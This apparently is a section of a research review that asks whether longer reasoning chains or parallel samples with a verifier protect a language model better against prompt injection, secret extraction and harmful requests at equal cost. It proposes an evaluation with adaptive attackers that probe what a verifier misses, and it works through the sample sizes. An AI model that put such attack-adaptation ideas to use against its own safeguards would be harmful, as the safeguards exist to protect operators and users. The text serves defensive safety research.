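An operator with a fixed budget can spend it on one long chain of thought, a higher effort setting, or several samples and a verifier. None of the safety studies so far shows which gives the most protection, because none compared a longer chain with parallel samples at the same cost. In July 2025 Wu and colleagues called the robustness of parallel methods "largely unexplored". Hägele and colleagues compared three kinds of scaling, but to separate types of error rather than to compare costs. A fair comparison would also have to choose among several definitions of "the same cost".

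### Four meanings of "the same compute"

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters can generate either one chain of 16,000 tokens or eight responses of 2,000 tokens each, from which a verifier with 1 billion parameters picks one. The model generates 16,000 reasoning tokens with either method.

One long chain and eight short responses don't require quite the same amount of arithmetic. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) uses the approximation that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token. By this estimate, the model performs 256 trillion operations under either method, and the verifier adds 32 trillion. The estimate leaves out the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the square of the length. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 8B, this work adds about 67 trillion operations to the long chain and 8 trillion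 to the eight short responses.

Suppose the service charges $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, for both the model and the verifier. To estimate waiting time, suppose the model writes 100 tokens a second.

| Unit | One chain of 16,000 tokens | Eight responses of 2,000 tokens, plus verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model writes | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Arithmetic operations | 323 trillion | 298 trillion |
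| Money | 1.9 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Waiting time | 160 seconds | 20 seconds, plus the verifier's check |

So parallel sampling uses slightly less arithmetic, costs more and is much faster. Small changes to the set-up can reverse this. If the 8-billion-parameter model acts as its own verifier, parallel sampling rises to about 529 trillion operations. The table also leaves out the cost of processing the prompt. If the prompt contains a 10,000-token web page, the model processes the page once for the long chain, which costs 0.3 cents. With eight samples and eight verifier calls, the page is processed 16 times, which costs 4.8 cents unless the provider discounts repeated text.

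The eight responses take only 20 seconds because the hardware can generate them in parallel. Galanti and colleagues explain that a chip serving a single user spends most of its time moving the model's weights out of memory, and one transfer can serve many responses at once. By their estimate, an Nvidia H100 can generate about 295 responses together before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With eight samples per request, that is enough for 36 simultaneous users. With more users than that, parallel samples add delay.

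Reasoning tokens are a particularly poor measure of cost for agents. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol from low to xhigh effort on software tasks it could solve at every effort level, the mean cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. About 44% of the increase came from input tokens, because the model took more steps and reread a growing history at each step.

A shared budget cap doesn't guarantee equal cost either. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash up to four times its normal allowance on mathematics problems. Choosing among three answers cost $0.176 per problem, while criticising and revising one answer cost $0.096 because the model often stopped early. The paper lists seven earlier comparisons that used a judge to select answers, and only two of them counted the judge's calls toward the budget.

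### Parallel and sequential sampling in mathematics and code

Researchers have compared the two kinds of scaling more directly in mathematics and programming. Gu, De and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* that parallel sampling did better in both. They tested Qwen3, R1-Distill and Gemini 2.5 models on 30 competition mathematics problems and 167 programming problems. In the parallel condition, a model answered each problem several times independently, and a majority vote (for mathematics) or a set of program tests (for code) selected one answer. In the sequential condition, the model saw its previous answer, or all of them, and answered again for up to eight rounds, with the last answer used as the final one.

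The comparison held the number of answers equal, but not the number of tokens. Models used fewer reasoning tokens in later rounds, sometimes under 2,000, so the sequential method often used fewer tokens overall as well as performing worse. In this method, the model finishes an answer and then starts another, whereas budget forcing extends a single chain of reasoning.

Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for why parallel sampling outperforms the sequential method. One was that parallel sampling does better only because it selects from several answers, so they applied the same selection to the sequential method's successive answers. In mathematics, voting over these answers did not help, and the gap remained even with a perfect selector. In programming, selection recovered correct programs that the model had later broken, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

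Long inputs might also have hurt the sequential method. To test this, the researchers put irrelevant code in front of programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of them with no added code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it, so length alone does not seem to be the cause.

The remaining explanation was that sequential sampling explores less, because a model that can see its earlier answers tends to repeat them. On one problem whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in both its seventh and eighth rounds, with almost the same working. In every model tested, successive answers were more alike than independent ones. When the researchers told the model which hidden tests its program had failed, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one.

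This is good evidence that repetition contributes to the gap, but the feedback test doesn't isolate its effect. Error messages from hidden tests lead a model to try something new, but they also give it information about what was wrong and when it can stop. Either the new approaches or this information could have produced the improvement.

Other studies disagree about which method is better. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that parallel sampling with a vote was up to 22% more accurate than budget forcing on small R1-Distill models at the same 16,000-token budget. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that sequential refinement solved about 49% of hard programming problems at 160,000 tokens, compared with 45% for parallel sampling. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found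 that sequential refinement outperformed parallel sampling in 43 of 45 comparisons at equal token budgets.

Much of this disagreement probably arises because the studies use "sequential" to mean different things. Zhang and colleagues had trained their model to check its own programs, so each new attempt began with a specific criticism of the last one. Adding "Wait" or asking for another answer provides no such criticism. Sharma and Chopra's models had no trained criticism either, but each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens. A parallel attempt that needed 6,000 tokens could not finish, while a sequential one could continue in the next step. The eight 2,000-token responses in the example above would have the same problem on any prompt that needs longer reasoning.

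### What could carry over to safety

Repetition could also affect safety, since a model can copy an earlier answer whether or not the answer can be checked. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests, separate chains for the same request sometimes led to different decisions, so sampling new chains may produce a refusal that extending one chain never would. But this variety only helps if a verifier can recognise the safe response, and a model that has already refused should repeat its refusal.

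The results on selection depend much more on having an answer that can be checked. Voting only works if answers can match, and program tests only work if the answer is a program. The closest equivalent in safety is protecting a secret, because the operator knows the passcode and can search every response for it. With a prompt injection, the operator doesn't know what the attacker has asked for. With a harmful request, another model usually has to judge the response. Operators also have nothing like the hidden tests that made sequential sampling work.

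The finding that long inputs did no harm may not apply to attacks. Gu and colleagues padded the prompt with ordinary code, but the earlier text in an attack may contain a planted instruction or the start of a harmful answer.

### Curves that turn and scores that divide

Even when methods are compared using the same unit of cost, the result can depend on the range of budgets tested. In one of the budget-forcing tests by Ghosal and colleagues, a model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Whether more reasoning appears to help therefore depends on which of these lengths a researcher tests. A hypothetical rival method that scored 80% at every budget would do worse than budget forcing at the first two lengths and better at the third.

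Measured safety can also change direction as compute increases, as it did in one of Zaremba and colleagues' tests. Detecting such a change requires at least three compute levels, and even three may miss it.

A score that combines safety and compute can hide even more, because the ranking of methods may depend on the compute limit chosen. *Saffron-1* defines an efficiency score as log(L/C)/A, where C is compute, A is the attack success rate and L is the compute limit. Suppose method X uses 50 units of compute and lets 30% of attacks through, while method Y uses 300 units and lets 10% through. With L = 500, X scores 7.7 and Y scores 5.1, so the method with three times as many successful attacks ranks first. With L = 1,000, X scores 10.0 and Y scores 12.0. The order reverses at L = 735.

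For any fixed attack success rate, the score also falls to zero as C approaches L. An operator who can use 300 units would probably want Y whatever its score. Plotting attack success against cost for each method avoids this problem, because readers can apply their own budget or safety requirement.

Prices can change the ranking too. Yang and colleagues found that, at DeepSeek's peak prices, a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5 was cheaper and more accurate on mathematics than V4.1 Flash choosing among three answers. At half those prices, Flash was cheaper but still less accurate. Researchers should publish token counts as well as dollar costs so others can update the comparison when prices change.

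### An experiment that could compare them

A direct comparison would test every method on one model, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which has effort settings and reasoning that researchers can read and edit. It would compare budget forcing, effort settings, best-of-N sampling with a safety verifier, and the same sampling with a random choice instead of the verifier. The last condition would show how much of any benefit comes from the verifier.

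Every prompt would run under every combination of method and compute level, in random order. The prompts should include harmful requests, planted instructions and attempts to extract a secret, along with harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to measure over-refusal. Testing five or more compute levels, from almost no reasoning to well past the model's usual length, could show whether a safety effect reverses as compute increases.

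The researchers would log the tokens, verifier calls, dollars and seconds that each run actually used. They could then plot attack success against the average actual usage at each requested level, much as Gema and colleagues plotted accuracy against actual reasoning length. They would average by requested level because sorting individual runs by their length would bring back the confounding that random assignment had removed.

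The judge must be independent of the verifier and must not know which method produced a response. It would score answers and reasoning separately. For parallel sampling, it should also score the reasoning in the discarded responses, because a secret could appear in any of the eight chains, and discarding a response protects the secret only if nobody can read that response.

Researchers also need to decide in advance what to do when a method produces no usable response. In Yang and colleagues' programming tests, having a model choose among three of its own programs lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points compared with a single attempt. The selection step had often returned no valid choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised accuracy to 3.6 points above a single attempt, with the same compute. The fallback rule can matter just as much in a safety test, as it did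 in the yes/no verifier example.

A fixed set of attacks would favour any method the attacks were not designed against. Attackers should therefore have time to adapt to each method, with the same number of tries and budget for each. Some might try to derail a long chain, while others might look for what the verifier misses. The researchers could then test every successful attack against the other methods and report success rates after one try and after many.

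Running one condition twice and comparing the two runs would also help check the error bars. If the analysis finds a difference between the runs, its error bars are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test on two samples from the same model.

### How many prompts it would need

Suppose one method has an attack success rate of 10% and another has 5%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% significance level. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for the number of prompts:

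N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here V = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)], and ρ is the correlation between a prompt's outcomes under the two methods. With separate sets of prompts, ρ is zero and V is 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375. N is then about 430 independent prompts per condition, or 860 in all.

Running the same prompts under both methods reduces noise in the comparison. Some prompts are harder for a model to resist under either method, and comparing the results prompt by prompt cancels that shared difficulty.

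| Correlation between the methods (ρ) | Prompts needed, each run under both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 432 |
| 0.3 | 309 |
| 0.5 | 227 |
| 0.69, the highest possible with these rates | 150 |

Kotawala found that pairing cut the required sample size by a median factor of 2.15 in 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. The reduction could be larger when comparing two settings of a single model, since these may well be more alike than two different models.

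New prompts add more information than repeated samples of the same prompts. Running 43 prompts ten times each gives 430 results, but if one run of a prompt succeeds, the next is more likely to succeed too. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, those 430 results carry about as much information as 78 independent ones. Results are also correlated across rewordings of one harmful request and across different requests inside one attack template. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

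Repeated runs still have some value because they average out the randomness in individual responses. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per question cut the variance by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

The full experiment would need more prompts than the basic calculation gives. Comparing every pair of four methods takes six tests, and a simple correction for this raises the number of prompts from 430 to about 670. Detecting a rise in over-refusal from 5% to 10% would require another set of harmless requests of similar size. Judging errors also increase the number needed. If the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones, true success rates of 10% and 5% appear as 13.5% and 9.25%. Even a single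 unpaired comparison then needs about 870 prompts per condition.
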